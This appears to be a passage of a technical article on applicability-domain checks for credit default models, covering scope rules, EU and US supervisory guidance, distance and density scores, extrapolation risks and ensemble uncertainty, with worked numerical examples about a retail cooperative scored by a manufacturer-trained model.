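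That limit does not exclude the factory company, which is a GmbH with a manufacturing code and passes every rule. If its parent collects its cash every evening, as happens in many corporate groups, its own accounts are a poor guide to whether it can pay. The lender could score the group's combined accounts instead, but the training data contained none. It would be sounder to add a tenth rule that sends any company with a corporate parent to a credit officer, although the model would then score fewer firms.

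Firms near a size limit can switch repeatedly between the model and the lender's other method. If the limit is 500,000 euros, a GmbH with assets of 480,000, 520,000, 490,000 and 510,000 euros in successive years would switch every year, and its PD would jump each time even though the firm had hardly changed. German accounting law avoids the same problem in its own size classes by reclassifying a company only after two consecutive years on the other side of a limit. Under that rule, the GmbH would keep the method it started with. The lender would occasionally use the model on a firm slightly below 500,000 euros, but 480,000 is only 0.04 lower on the log scale, where the training firms have a standard deviation of 1.0. If a firm falls to 200,000, the lender should stop using the model for it at once.

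Inflation moves firms across the limits too. If prices rise by 20%, a firm with 420,000 euros of assets reaches 504,000 without having grown, so a review of the model should also adjust the limits.

The last case is a group that is present in training but has hardly any failures. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 firms make drinks and three of them defaulted. Their default rate is 3%, the same as in the whole sample, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. Three failures also give almost no information about how well the model ranks these firms. If the true AUC is 0.78, the AUC measured on three failures and 97 survivors has a standard error of about 0.16, so a result near 0.5 would not be surprising.

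The lender therefore has no evidence on whether the model works for drinks makers. A separate model for them is not an option, since Förstemann's model for agriculture did worse than the pooled one even though it had 22 failures to learn from. The lender can only argue from how similar the businesses are. The EBA's guidelines put borrowers in one rating system if they have common drivers of risk and "fundamentally comparable availability of credit-related information". Drinks makers buy ingredients, run bottling lines and sell to supermarkets much as food makers do, so a credit expert could reasonably keep them in scope. The same expert would leave out petroleum processors, because they depend on the oil price in a way that other manufacturers do not.

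The statement should give the number of failures in each group and mark the drinks makers as included by analogy. At a default rate of 3%, about eight failures among 270 firms would bring the upper end of the interval below 6%, twice the rate in the sample. Until then, the lender is relying on the expert's judgement, and the record should show this.

### What bank supervisors expect

Some EU banks have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own probability-of-default (PD) models. A model's scope is a legal matter for these banks, because a large enough extension to new kinds of borrower can require the supervisor's approval. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA streamlines supervisory approvals for IRB model changes* (2026) reports that the EBA issued final draft standards in March 2026 for judging how material such an extension is.

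The EBA's 2017 guidelines, which have applied since January 2021, tell these banks how to show that their data represent the borrowers they lend to. For the data used to build the ranking, a bank has to compare four things with its current portfolio:

- the scope of application, meaning the types of borrower that the model covers
- the definition of default
- the distribution of the relevant risk characteristics
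- lending standards and recovery policies

For the data used to set the level of its probabilities of default, the bank must also compare the underlying economic and market conditions with current and foreseeable ones. It must choose its statistical tests in advance, and where tests are impossible it must at least make a qualitative comparison. If it buys data from outside, it must get enough information from the supplier to make these comparisons.

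The EBA lets the ranking data contain a different proportion of defaults from the portfolio, provided that there are enough defaults and the bank documents the difference. This is sound under prior shift because the AUC doesn't change. If the ranges of key characteristics differ materially, the bank should use another sample or a subset, or add the characteristic to the model as an input. It must also correct the bias in the level of the PDs.

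These comparisons are between whole portfolios. The EBA defines the application portfolio as the borrowers within the model's scope at the time of estimation. A bank that had no cooperatives among its borrowers then could meet all the requirements, and the first few to arrive afterwards would barely change the distributions it checks in its annual review. A bank that wants to avoid using the model on any individual firm it doesn't suit also needs rules that check each case.

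The EBA's *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026), a discussion paper published in February that does not bind the EBA, suggests treating the data for building a model separately from the data for testing it. Banks would have more freedom in choosing the data for building a model, but test data would still have to be representative, since a test on the wrong borrowers can give a biased result. The requirements for setting the level of the PDs would not change. The idea comes from draft guidelines on credit conversion factors that the EBA (2025) published for comment. These factors are estimates of how much of an unused credit line a borrower will have drawn by the time it defaults.

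It seems right to require that a model be tested on the kind of cases it will be used on, but not that it be trained on them. A lender could score shops with a formula built on manufacturers if it had shown, on shops with known outcomes, that the formula ranked them well. Testing the formula on more manufacturers could not show this. But the test on shops is useful only if enough of them have failed, and three failures are too few.

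The banks disagreed about the proposal, though the national associations in the European Banking Federation's *EBF Response to the EBA Discussion Paper* (2026) generally supported extending it to probabilities of default. They wanted more weight on how a model performs and less on whether its development sample matches the portfolio, with wider tolerances and expert judgement where defaults are rare. They also insisted that an imperfect match should not automatically lead to a margin of conservatism. However, performance is hardest to measure in portfolios with few defaults, so there the federation's request would loosen the check on the data without replacing it with a reliable test.

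The German Banking Industry Committee's *Comments Discussion paper on Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026) took the opposite view. It considered the existing PD rules adequate and expected the change to bring more modelling and paperwork for little gain in accuracy. The change would relax the rules, but the committee worried throughout about one-off costs, including the approvals that a changed model may need. Neither body gave figures on how much a mismatch reduces accuracy, which the EBA would need in order to decide.

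The rules that the EBA proposed to copy were unfinished in the summer. In June the European Central Bank removed the material on credit conversion factors from its guide to internal models while it waited for the EBA's guidelines, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*. Wilkes (2026) reported in *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive* that in November the EBA was aiming to advise on future revisions of the capital rules before the end of the year. The 2017 requirements apply unless the EBA amends them.

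American regulators take a much looser approach. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with two other federal bank regulators on 17 April 2026, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It does not list dimensions to compare. The regulators warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and that even an accurate model can be very risky if a bank misapplies it. They say a bank that extends a model beyond its original application should consider further analysis of the new use and its limitations, and review whether its existing controls are enough.

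The regulators state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. The guidance covers machine-learning models except generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving, so a bank that used a language model to assess loan applications would have to devise its own controls.

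The nine scope rules would probably not count as a model under SR 26-2, because its definition excludes deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank could therefore validate its PD model thoroughly and never test the rules that determine which firms the model scores.

### Labels and accounts

Scope rules rely on labels such as industry code and legal form, which are an imperfect guide to a firm's accounts. For example, a GmbH might design electronic devices, buy the components and pay a contractor abroad to assemble them. If it has a manufacturing code, assets of 600,000 euros, an equity ratio of 0.10 and sales of 3.2 times its assets, it passes all nine rules, although its accounts are nearly the same as the retail cooperative's and probably unlike those of any training firm. An unlisted stock corporation that makes machine parts fails solely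 because of its legal form, even if its ratios exactly match the training sample's averages.

The lender may well be wrong to exclude the machine-parts maker, since Förstemann's pooled model ranked stock corporations about as well as GmbHs. But that model was trained on some stock corporations and the invented model was not, so the lender cannot be sure without outcome data of its own.

Adding rules would make this worse. If a typical applicant had a 95% chance of passing each rule, and the rules were independent, only 63% of applicants would pass all nine. A tenth rule would reduce coverage to 60%, and the electronics designer would still pass unless that rule happened to be about outsourcing. But the lender already has the designer's accounts and can compare the ratios in them with those of the 1,000 training firms.

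## Measuring how far a single case lies from the training data

The electronics designer passed all nine scope rules, but its accounts look like a shop's. To detect such a firm, the lender can calculate a dissimilarity score, which rises as a firm's inputs get further from those of the training firms. The lender can calculate the score on the day of the application because it doesn't require an outcome. *Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) describes a chemistry software library with eleven checks of this kind, which differ mainly in whether they measure distance from the edges of the training data, from its centre or from individual training cases.

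Most scores first put the inputs on a common scale, z = (x − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the training firms. The retail cooperative's equity ratio of 0.10 becomes (0.10 − 0.30) / 0.15 = −1.33. Its log assets become −2.5, and its sales/assets ratio becomes 3.6.

### Ranges and hulls

The simplest check is to record the lowest and highest value of each input among the training firms, and accept a new firm if all its inputs fall within those ranges. Suppose the 1,000 manufacturers had equity/assets from 0.01 to 0.85, log assets from 13.1 to 17.7 and sales/assets from 0.2 to 3.0. The cooperative is slightly outside the range for log assets and well outside it for sales/assets. The designer's log assets are just above the minimum, but its sales/assets ratio is also out of range.

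One bad record can ruin this check. If a misplaced decimal point gave one manufacturer sales of 14 times its assets, the upper limit would rise to 14 and the designer would pass. The check also tests each input separately. A coffee roaster with assets of 40 million euros (17.5 on the log scale), an equity ratio of 0.30 and sales of 2.9 times its assets would pass because each figure is within its range, though perhaps no training firm combined that size with such high sales.

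The convex hull deals with combinations. It is the smallest shape without dents that contains every training firm, and a new firm x lies inside it if x is a weighted average of training firms:

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ, with no λ below zero and all of them adding up to 1

A standard optimisation routine can check whether such weights exist. The hull would probably exclude the roaster, but it can include a lot of empty space. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of training points arranged in a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, argue that a large gap between clusters of field samples should count as outside the training data even though it lies inside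 the hull. With dozens of inputs, the hull excludes too much. A case falls outside if it is more extreme than the training cases in any single direction, and there are so many directions that most new cases fall outside, even those from the training population.

### Distance from the average firm

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a firm lies from the average training firm, allowing for the correlations between inputs:

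D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here m is the list of training means and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how the inputs vary and move together. If the inputs are uncorrelated, D² is just the sum of the squared z-values, which for the cooperative is 1.78 + 6.25 + 12.96 = 21.0. If log assets and sales/assets have a correlation r, their two terms become

(z₂² − 2r·z₂z₃ + z₃²) / (1 − r²)

With r = −0.5 this is (6.25 − 9.00 + 12.96) / 0.75 = 13.6, and the total falls to 15.4 because a negative correlation means that small manufacturers tend to have high sales for their assets, so the cooperative's combination is slightly less unusual. When all three inputs follow bell curves, 95% of training firms score below 7.8, and the cooperative scores far above that in both cases.

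Leverage comes from regression, where it measures how strongly a case would pull the fitted line towards itself. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, give it as h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where x is the case's inputs and X is the table of training inputs. If X includes a column of ones for the model's constant, h equals 1/n + D²/(n − 1), where n is the number of training cases and D is the case's Mahalanobis distance from their mean. For the cooperative that is 0.001 + 15.4/999, or about 0.016. This is above the usual warning level of three times the number of fitted weights divided by the number of training cases, here 3 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.012.

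Leverage therefore contains the same information as D² and differs only in its limit. A leverage of 0.012 corresponds to a D² of 11.0, which about 1% of firms would exceed if the data were normally distributed, compared with 5% for the D² limit of 7.8. Hotelling's T², which Adamczyk and Staniszewski list as another check, is the same distance multiplied by n/(n + 1). Running all three and going by the majority therefore adds no independent evidence.

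The table assumes the correlation of −0.5. The second cooperative is the one with a typical manufacturer's accounts.

| Firm | Equity / assets | Log assets | Sales / assets | Within every range | D² (limit 7.8) | Leverage (limit 0.012) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail cooperative | 0.10 | 13.0 | 3.2 | no | 15.4 | 0.016 |
| Electronics designer | 0.10 | 13.3 | 3.2 | no | 14.9 | 0.016 |
| Coffee roaster | 0.30 | 17.5 | 2.9 | yes | 25.3 | 0.026 |
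| Second cooperative | 0.30 | 15.4 | 1.4 | yes | 0.0 | 0.001 |

The roaster, which passed the range check, is the most unusual of the four. The second cooperative gets almost the best possible score, and would with any method in this section, because legal form is not an input. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) make the general point that a distance can detect covariate shift, but only outcomes from the new population can reveal concept shift.

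D² also treats the training data as one cloud around one centre. Suppose that half of the manufacturers were heavy plants with sales/assets of 0.9 and the other half were workshops with 1.9. The mean would still be 1.4 and the standard deviation 0.5. A firm at 1.4 would count as perfectly typical on this input, although no training firm would be near that value.

### Distance from individual firms

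A nearest-neighbour score avoids this mistake because it ignores the centre and measures the distance to the most similar training firm:

d = minimum over i of √[(z₁ − zᵢ₁)² + (z₂ − zᵢ₂)² + (z₃ − zᵢ₃)²]

Suppose the closest manufacturer to the cooperative is a furniture workshop with an equity ratio of 0.15, log assets of 13.5 and sales/assets of 2.5. They differ by 0.33, 0.5 and 1.4 standard deviations, so the distance is √(0.11 + 0.25 + 1.96) = 1.52. In a training set of 1,000 firms with normally distributed inputs, a firm's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.25 away, so the cooperative's is about six times as far.

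The nearest firm may itself be an outlier or a data-entry error, so analysts often use several neighbours. Khurshid and colleagues tried the distance to the fifth-nearest case and the mean distance to the nearest five. They also tried the length of the average vector from the new case to those five, which is short when the neighbours surround the case and long when they all lie on one side. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes mapping software that reports both a case's distance from the training points and how densely they lie around it.

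Schultz and colleagues work with density directly. Their method, kernel density estimation, places a small bump on every training case and adds the bumps up, so that the total is high where training cases crowd together. Each bump has the height 1 − u², where u is the distance from the training case divided by a chosen width, and it is zero beyond that width. The score is

d = 1 − (density at the new case) / (highest density at any training case)

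A case scores 0 at the most crowded spot in the data and 1 if no training case lies within the chosen width. If that width is less than 1.52, the cooperative scores exactly 1. A football club would also score 1, because the score does not distinguish a firm just outside the data from one far outside it.

The score is also easy to misread as a percentage. For bell-curve data the density ratio is e^(−D²/2) and the score is one minus that ratio, so half of the training firms score above 0.69 with three inputs and above 0.99 with ten. A sensible cut-off can therefore be very close to 1.

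### Weighting inputs by their importance

None of these scores takes account of what the model does with its inputs. If a model barely uses sales/assets, a firm with odd sales gets nearly the same prediction as one with ordinary sales. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, built this into a score for environmental maps, where scientists train a model at a few field sites and then predict for a whole continent. They multiply each standardised input by its importance to the model, w, find the nearest training case, and divide by the average distance d̄ between pairs of training cases:

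DI = (1/d̄) × minimum over i of √[Σⱼ wⱼ²(zⱼ − zᵢⱼ)²]

The area of applicability is the part of the map where the dissimilarity index (DI) stays below a limit. The limit comes from the DI scores of the training cases, each measured to the nearest case in a different cross-validation fold. Folds are the portions of the data that analysts hold out in turn to test the model. Meyer and Pebesma set the limit at the 95th percentile of the training cases' scores. *waywiser* (2023) describes the method with a limit equal to the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

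With equal weights, the average distance between two manufacturers is about 2.2, so the cooperative's index is 1.52 / 2.2 = 0.69, compared with about 0.11 for a typical training firm. If the model instead gives standardised equity a weight of 0.9, log assets 0.3 and sales/assets 0.1, the cooperative's distance to the furniture workshop is 0.36 and the average distance between manufacturers is about 1.14. The index then drops to 0.32, or lower if another firm is closer on the weighted scale. With Z′, weighting would instead make the cooperative's sales count for more, because almost all of its points came from sales.

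The weights reflect which variables mattered among manufacturers. If sales predict failure poorly for factories but well for shops, weighting shrinks the difference that should have served as a warning. It makes sense to look at both versions, since the weighted index shows how much a firm's unusual values affect this model's prediction, and the unweighted one shows how unusual the firm is.

### Choices that change the score

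A case's distance from the training data also depends on whether a variable is measured on its original scale or a log scale. If log assets follow a bell curve with mean 15.5 and standard deviation 1.0, assets in euros have a mean of about 8.9 million and a standard deviation of about 11.7 million. The cooperative's 442,000 euros are then only 0.7 standard deviations below the mean, instead of 2.5 on the log scale. Meyer and Pebesma point out that a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, gives the same predictions on either scale, because trees use only the order of the values. But its area of applicability could change a great deal. The analyst should use the scale on which differences matter for risk, which for firm size is usually the log.

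Categorical inputs are hard to include in a distance. An analyst can code each sector as a column of zeros and ones and standardise it like the other inputs. But only two of the 1,000 manufacturers process petroleum, so the petroleum column has a standard deviation of 0.045, and a petroleum processor would lie 22 standard deviations from almost every other firm on that column. Legal form is a worse problem because no training firm is a cooperative. The cooperative column has a standard deviation of zero, and software commonly drops it, so the score omits the one fact that separates the second cooperative from the training firms.

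Gower's distance is a common solution to this problem. It divides each numerical difference by the input's range, counts a category mismatch as 1, and averages the results. For the cooperative and the furniture workshop, the numerical differences are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.25, and sector and legal form add 1 each, for an average of 0.48. The two mismatches account for 83% of the total. A difference in legal form counts as much as the gap between the smallest and the largest manufacturer, a strong assumption that nobody has tested. It is cleaner to leave categories to the scope rules and measure distance only on the numbers.

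Filling in a missing value with an average can make an unusual firm look normal. Small German companies need not publish their sales. If the analyst fills in the manufacturers' mean of 1.4, the cooperative's D² without correlations falls from 21.0 to 8.0, barely above the limit of 7.8. D² calculated on the two known inputs alone is also 8.0, but the limit for two inputs is 6.0, so the firm exceeds it more clearly. The firm's PD would also depend on the filled-in sales figure, so the lender does better to treat the missing input as a failed rule.

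Irrelevant inputs can hide how unusual a case is. Suppose the analyst adds twenty figures that have nothing to do with default, and the cooperative is ordinary on all of them. Each adds about 1 to D², which rises from 15.4 to 35.4. The limit for 23 inputs is 35.2, so the cooperative, which had scored twice the limit, is now just above it. With thirty irrelevant inputs it would fall below the limit. Schultz and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in data on how atoms spread through metals. Their filter worked better with 25 or 50 inputs than with larger sets of up to 1,000, by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they recommend reducing the inputs to about 50 or fewer.

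Images and text have no short list of meaningful inputs to compare. The pixel-by-pixel distance between two photographs mostly reflects their patterns of light and dark, so it is a poor guide to whether both show a cat. Analysts therefore often measure distance in an embedding, the list of numbers that a neural network computes internally to represent each case. Embeddings can also mislead. Benson and colleagues worry that one number in an embedding may stand for forest in one region and irrigated cropland in another, so that a field looks close to the forests on which a model was trained.

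One study tried to improve on distance between embeddings by rewriting each embedding as a longer list of 1,024 numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number would stand for one thing. The study trained simple models to predict tree height and land elevation from two kinds of satellite embedding, and tested them on 88 held-out regions or climates for each target. For tree height, distance between the longer lists ranked the errors better than distance between the embeddings in 77 of the 88 tests with one kind of embedding and 75 with the other. For elevation, it was no better in 47 and 39 of the 88 tests, respectively.

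With one of the two embeddings, a longer list of numbers made from random directions did as well on tree height as the trained list. So the gain there came from having few non-zero numbers, not from the meanings the network was supposed to have learned. Benson and colleagues conclude that analysts must check such a score against held-out errors for every new target.

### How well distance predicts error

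Meyer and Pebesma tested their index on simulated data, where they knew the true value everywhere. They calculated 81 artificial maps of Europe from climate variables, sampled 25 to 100 points from each, trained random forests on the samples and compared the predictions with the maps. With repeats, this gave 972 runs. Inside the area of applicability, the true error matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average, but they had picked the 95th percentile as the cutoff because it produced that match. The difference between errors inside and outside the area is better evidence for the index. In one run that they describe in detail, the typical error was 0.07 inside and 0.38 outside, while cross-validation had estimated 0.08. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error, and 0.62 without the importance weights.

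These maps were easy to predict because the outcome was an exact function of the inputs. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between distance and error where the inputs explain little of the outcome, since most of the error then has other causes. Company default is an example, because most firms with poor accounts survive, and a firm's distance from the training data cannot explain why it failed when others did not.

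Schultz and colleagues trained four types of model on four real data sets on metals and superconductors and one synthetic data set. They held out random fifths of the data and also whole clusters of similar cases, so that some test cases were very unlike the training cases. They then sorted the test cases into ten groups by density score, and called a group bad if the model did worse on it than guessing the average. In 16 of the 20 combinations of data and model, a single cut-off on the density score separated the good groups from the bad ones perfectly. However, they chose each cut-off on the same ten groups they used to judge it, and they warn that this can make the result look better than it should.

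The filter did much worse on single predictions. Its performance was measured by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted predictions that are good) with recall (the share of good predictions that the filter accepts), and values above 0.7 counted as a success. But in 7 of the 20 combinations, the cut-off with the best F1 accepted nearly every case. For random forests on superconductors, 62% of the predictions were good, so accepting everything gives an F1 of 0.77, which counts as a success without any filtering.

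Their closest parallel to the lender's problem is a model trained on steels. Alloys based on copper or aluminium scored at or near 1, and the best cut-off separated them from the steels almost perfectly. The test included only 15 of these foreign alloys and had no measured outcomes for them, so it shows that the score can be used to distinguish a foreign group, but not how badly the model would have performed on it.

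Khurshid and colleagues tested familiarity scores on five public data sets, including house prices and wine quality, with seven regression models. For each score, they sorted the test cases from most to least familiar and measured what share a user could accept before the average error passed a fixed limit. The share was 48% for leverage and 46% for the distance to the fifth-nearest case, but only 25% for the distance to the single nearest case. This is a reason to use several neighbours, which the original area-of-applicability index does not do. The best score, at 62%, was the disagreement among copies of the model trained on resampled data, which is a form of model uncertainty rather than a distance.

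The test cases in that comparison were a random 30% of the same data, so none came from a different population. The result concerns which cases are hard within a familiar population, so a lender can't use it to rank methods for spotting shops among manufacturers. The scores were also erratic, with leverage allowing 68% on Californian house prices and 27% on wine.

*Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) reports how much error can be caught by measuring distance from the training data, in a model that predicts the number of fungal species in soil. The worst tenth of the predictions, 1,185 samples, accounted for 39.7% of the total error. In the network's embedding, these samples lay 0.83 standard deviations further from the training data than the rest. But flagging the most distant tenth caught only 1.6 times as much error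 as flagging a tenth at random. That is about 16% of the total, compared with the 39.7% that a perfect filter would catch.

These models all predict a quantity that can be observed later, so each case has a measurable error. A default model instead gives a firm a probability of default (PD), say 3%, and whether that firm then defaults is almost no evidence of whether 3% was right. Errors in PDs can be measured only across groups of firms. If 30 of 1,000 firms default, dividing the firms into ten groups by distance from the training data leaves about three defaults per group, too few to tell whether the PDs get worse with distance.

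### Whether distance filters are too strict

The main objection to distance filters is that a good model may predict well far from its training data, so the filter rejects sound predictions. *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks* makes this case for drug design. It was published by Variational AI, which sells its own prediction model. ResNeXt, a neural network, picks the correct label out of 1,000 for 80.9% of photographs, and it does no worse on photographs that are far, pixel by pixel, from any training photograph. In chemistry, a common filter rejects molecules more than 0.4 or 0.6 from the nearest tested molecule, on a scale where 1 means the two have no fragments in common. Most drug-like molecules are further than 0.6 from any molecule tested on the usual targets, so such a filter would confine chemists to minor variations on known drugs.

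Other models have also lost little performance on cases that were rare or absent in their training data. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained a network to recognise cancer in tissue images from one Dutch hospital and tested it on images from another, which prepares and stains its slides differently. The AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.94. Förstemann's pooled company model ranked cooperatives almost as well as firms in general, although its training data included few cooperatives.

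The photographs are a weak example, because the test pictures come from the same 1,000 categories as the training pictures, with about a thousand training examples of each. A cat photographed against a dark wall may be far from every training image in pixels, but the network has seen many ordinary cats like it. The example shows that pixels are a bad basis for a distance, but it doesn't show whether the network could handle something truly foreign.

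For molecules, Variational AI's own results support the case for a filter. On data for 37 drug targets, the error rose with distance from the training data for every type of model it tried, from a simple average of the nearest known molecules to its own deep network. With random forests, the error also rose for every distance measure it tried. Close to the training data, predicted potency was typically off by a factor of about 3. Variational AI argues that an error of a factor of 26, which corresponds to the higher error levels it discusses, would still separate a potent molecule from an inactive one. That is a fair point about usefulness, so the filter's limit should depend on how much error the user can tolerate.

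Some filters discard many good predictions. In the data on atoms in metals, Schultz and colleagues found that a cut-off strict enough to make 95% of the accepted materials suitable would accept only 20% of all the suitable ones. Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, applied the same density score to a model of how easily electrons leave a material's surface, trained on 58,332 surfaces. On data with known outcomes, a filter with a cut-off of 0.97 rightly rejected 9.4% of cases, wrongly accepted 0.64% and wrongly rejected between 4% and 6%, so about a third of the rejected predictions were good. The last figure is a range because the paper's total for correct decisions does not match its parts.

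The same study shows that a model's error depends heavily on how a case differs from the training data. When Meng and colleagues left whole materials out of the training data, the average error rose only from 0.104 to 0.12 electronvolts. When they left out the surfaces with the most extreme values, the average error on those surfaces was 1.87 electronvolts. A new material can still resemble materials in the training data, but the model could not interpolate to values outside the range it was trained on.

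Supporters and critics of filters partly disagree about what a high score means. According to Meyer and Pebesma, a large distance means that the error measured on the training data no longer applies and the actual error is unknown, not that the error is necessarily large. Suppose a logistic default model gives standardised sales a weight of −0.5. At the cooperative's value of 3.6, it reduces the log-odds of default by 1.8. If the benefit of higher sales stops at 2 standard deviations, the correct reduction is 1.0, and the model understates the cooperative's odds of default by a factor of 2.2. If the benefit continues, the model is right. The training data contain hardly any manufacturers beyond 2 standard deviations, so we cannot tell from them which is true.

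How strict the filter should be depends on the harm done by a wrong rejection. Meng and colleagues had about 11 million candidate surfaces and kept 95% of them, so losing some good ones hardly mattered. For a drug chemist looking for something new, a strict filter would rule out most of the search. When a lender's filter rejects a firm, a credit officer usually spends some hours reading the accounts, while a PD that is too low by half can mean a loan at the wrong price for years. The lender can therefore use a stricter filter than the chemist, as long as foreign firms are a small part of its business.

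## Whether the model's own uncertainty gives a warning

A separate distance score takes work to build, and it rejects some firms that the model would have handled well. The probability of default (PD) that the model already returns is not a reliable substitute, because the formula gives figures as low as 0.1% to firms unlike any in its training data as well as to kinds of firms that were common there and almost never failed.

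### Extreme probabilities far from the data

Suppose that fitting the invented model to the 1,000 manufacturers gave this formula, with each input in standard deviations from its mean:

log-odds of default = −3.9 − 0.9 × equity/assets − 0.3 × log assets − 0.5 × sales/assets

An average manufacturer has a value of zero for every input and a PD of 2.0%. If only its sales rise, each additional standard deviation lowers the log-odds by 0.5, without limit.

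| Sales / assets | Standard deviations above the mean | PD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.33% |
| 6.4 | 10 | 0.014% |
| 11.4 | 20 | about one in a million |

No training firm had sales above 3.0 times its assets, and 30 failures among 1,000 firms cannot support an estimate of one in a million. That estimate comes entirely from extending a straight line. In most directions away from the data, the PD moves towards 0 or 1 in the same way.

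A moderate PD is no better a sign of whether the model applies. For the retail cooperative, thin equity adds 1.2 to the log-odds, small size adds 0.75 and high sales subtract 1.8. These effects nearly cancel, so its PD is 2.3%, close to that of the average manufacturer.

The standard error of the log-odds is more informative. It reflects how uncertain the fitted weights are, and an error in a weight matters more when the input it multiplies is large. With 30 failures, the standard error would be roughly 0.3 for the average manufacturer and 0.8 for the cooperative, so the 95% interval for the PD runs from about 1% to 3% for the manufacturer and from about 0.5% to 10% for the cooperative. The wider interval does give a warning, but the calculation assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data.

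A decision tree, by contrast, sorts firms by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives each firm the default rate of the group it ends up in. Suppose the last group contains the 50 manufacturers with sales above 2.2 times their assets, and one of them failed. The shop with sales of 3.2 times its assets and a trader with sales of 11.4 times its assets both get a PD of 2%. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (Kasahara, Peters and Xu, 2026) explains that a model that combines many trees also returns the value it learned at the edge of its data. Neural networks tend to continue along a straight line instead, as the logistic model does.

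### Fuel use on unfamiliar ships

Kasahara and colleagues tested how much this matters for ship fuel consumption, where physics offers a guide because the power a ship needs rises with the cube of its speed. They matched hourly tracking data to the annual fuel consumption that ships report under EU rules, which gave 2,443 ship-years for dry bulk carriers (ships that carry loose cargo such as ore) and 1,036 for container ships. They compared the official engineering calculation, regressions that kept the engineering formula but estimated some of its numbers from the data, and flexible machine-learning models with no physics imposed.

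The flexible models predicted total fuel use well for the kind of ship they were trained on. After training on data from 2019 and 2020, every estimated model came within a few percent of the total fuel that bulk carriers reported for 2021, while the official calculation was 6.5% too high.

The models differed when Kasahara and colleagues trained them on bulk carriers and tested them on container ships, which are faster and have different hulls and engines, and vice versa. The engineering calculation, with one or two numbers refitted, stayed within a few percent in both directions. The flexible models did worst, and those built from trees predicted far too much fuel for bulk carriers and far too little for container ships. The researchers also hypothetically changed every ship's speed by up to 20%. The flexible models predicted almost no change in fuel use, an error large enough to reverse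 the result of a cost-benefit calculation on slowing ships down. No ship made these speed changes, so this test compared the models with the cube law instead of observed fuel use.

When the researchers held out the slowest or fastest quarter of bulk carriers, the flexible models did considerably better than the models with a fixed cube law. A regression that kept the physical formula's form but estimated all its coefficients from the data lost most of the response to speed, much as the flexible models did. The behaviour of trees at the edge of their data explains only part of the failure, because the tree models departed from the formula by a modest amount when the researchers replaced reported fuel use with the formula's output.

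Distance was also a mixed signal. In the test across ship types, 90% of bulk carriers and all container ships lay further out than 95% of the training ships, measured on the flexible models' inputs. But in the tests that held out a quarter of the ships, the tree models' errors had little relation to distance.

A lender can require that more equity never raises the probability of default (PD), which rules out some absurd results, but it has no physical law like the cube law that determines how much the PD should fall.

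### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models that analysts fit to the same problem with some random variation, for example by giving each model a different random resample of the training firms. If the models disagree about a new firm, the data are not enough to determine the answer. In the comparison by Khurshid and colleagues, this disagreement performed better than every distance score, but all their test cases came from the training population.

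The danger is that the models agree because they share a gap in their data. Suppose the lender fits five tree models to resamples of the 1,000 manufacturers.

| | Five PDs | Average | True PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average manufacturer | 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.1%, 1.9%, 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Retail cooperative | 2.2%, 2.4%, 2.3%, 2.1%, 2.5% | 2.3% | 6.0% |

The spread is 0.4 percentage points in both rows, but among 1,000 such cooperatives the ensemble would predict 23 failures when 60 would occur. No resample contains a shop, so all five models group the cooperative with the manufacturers that have the highest sales. Resampling shows how much the answer depends on which manufacturers are in the data, so it cannot reveal an error that would occur whichever manufacturers were sampled.

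Five logistic models would probably disagree more. If their weights on sales ranged from −0.3 to −0.7, their predicted odds of default for the cooperative would differ by a factor of about four because of that input alone. The strength of the warning therefore depends on the type of model as well as on the firm. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) supports this for tabular data. It compared several ensemble methods on data shifted towards the tails, and the method with the highest model uncertainty on one dataset did not have the highest on another, so a cut-off that suits one method may be useless for another.

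*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for tabular foundation models, neural networks that learn from millions of artificial datasets and then predict on a new table without further training. The test briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its original predictions on a batch of new cases while still predicting correctly on a set of familiar cases with known outcomes. If the new cases resemble the familiar ones, the two aims conflict and accuracy on the familiar cases falls. If the new cases are unlike them, the aims hardly interfere, so an unusually small drop in accuracy serves as the warning.

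On 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 other detectors at catching shifts that harmed accuracy, and it raised fewer false alarms on harmless shifts. The proof that it works covers only very large shifts, and the condition the proof requires held on none of the ten datasets where the researchers checked it. They also used known shifted data, which a lender would not have, to choose one setting for their main comparison. The method judges a batch, so it could not assess a single cooperative's application.

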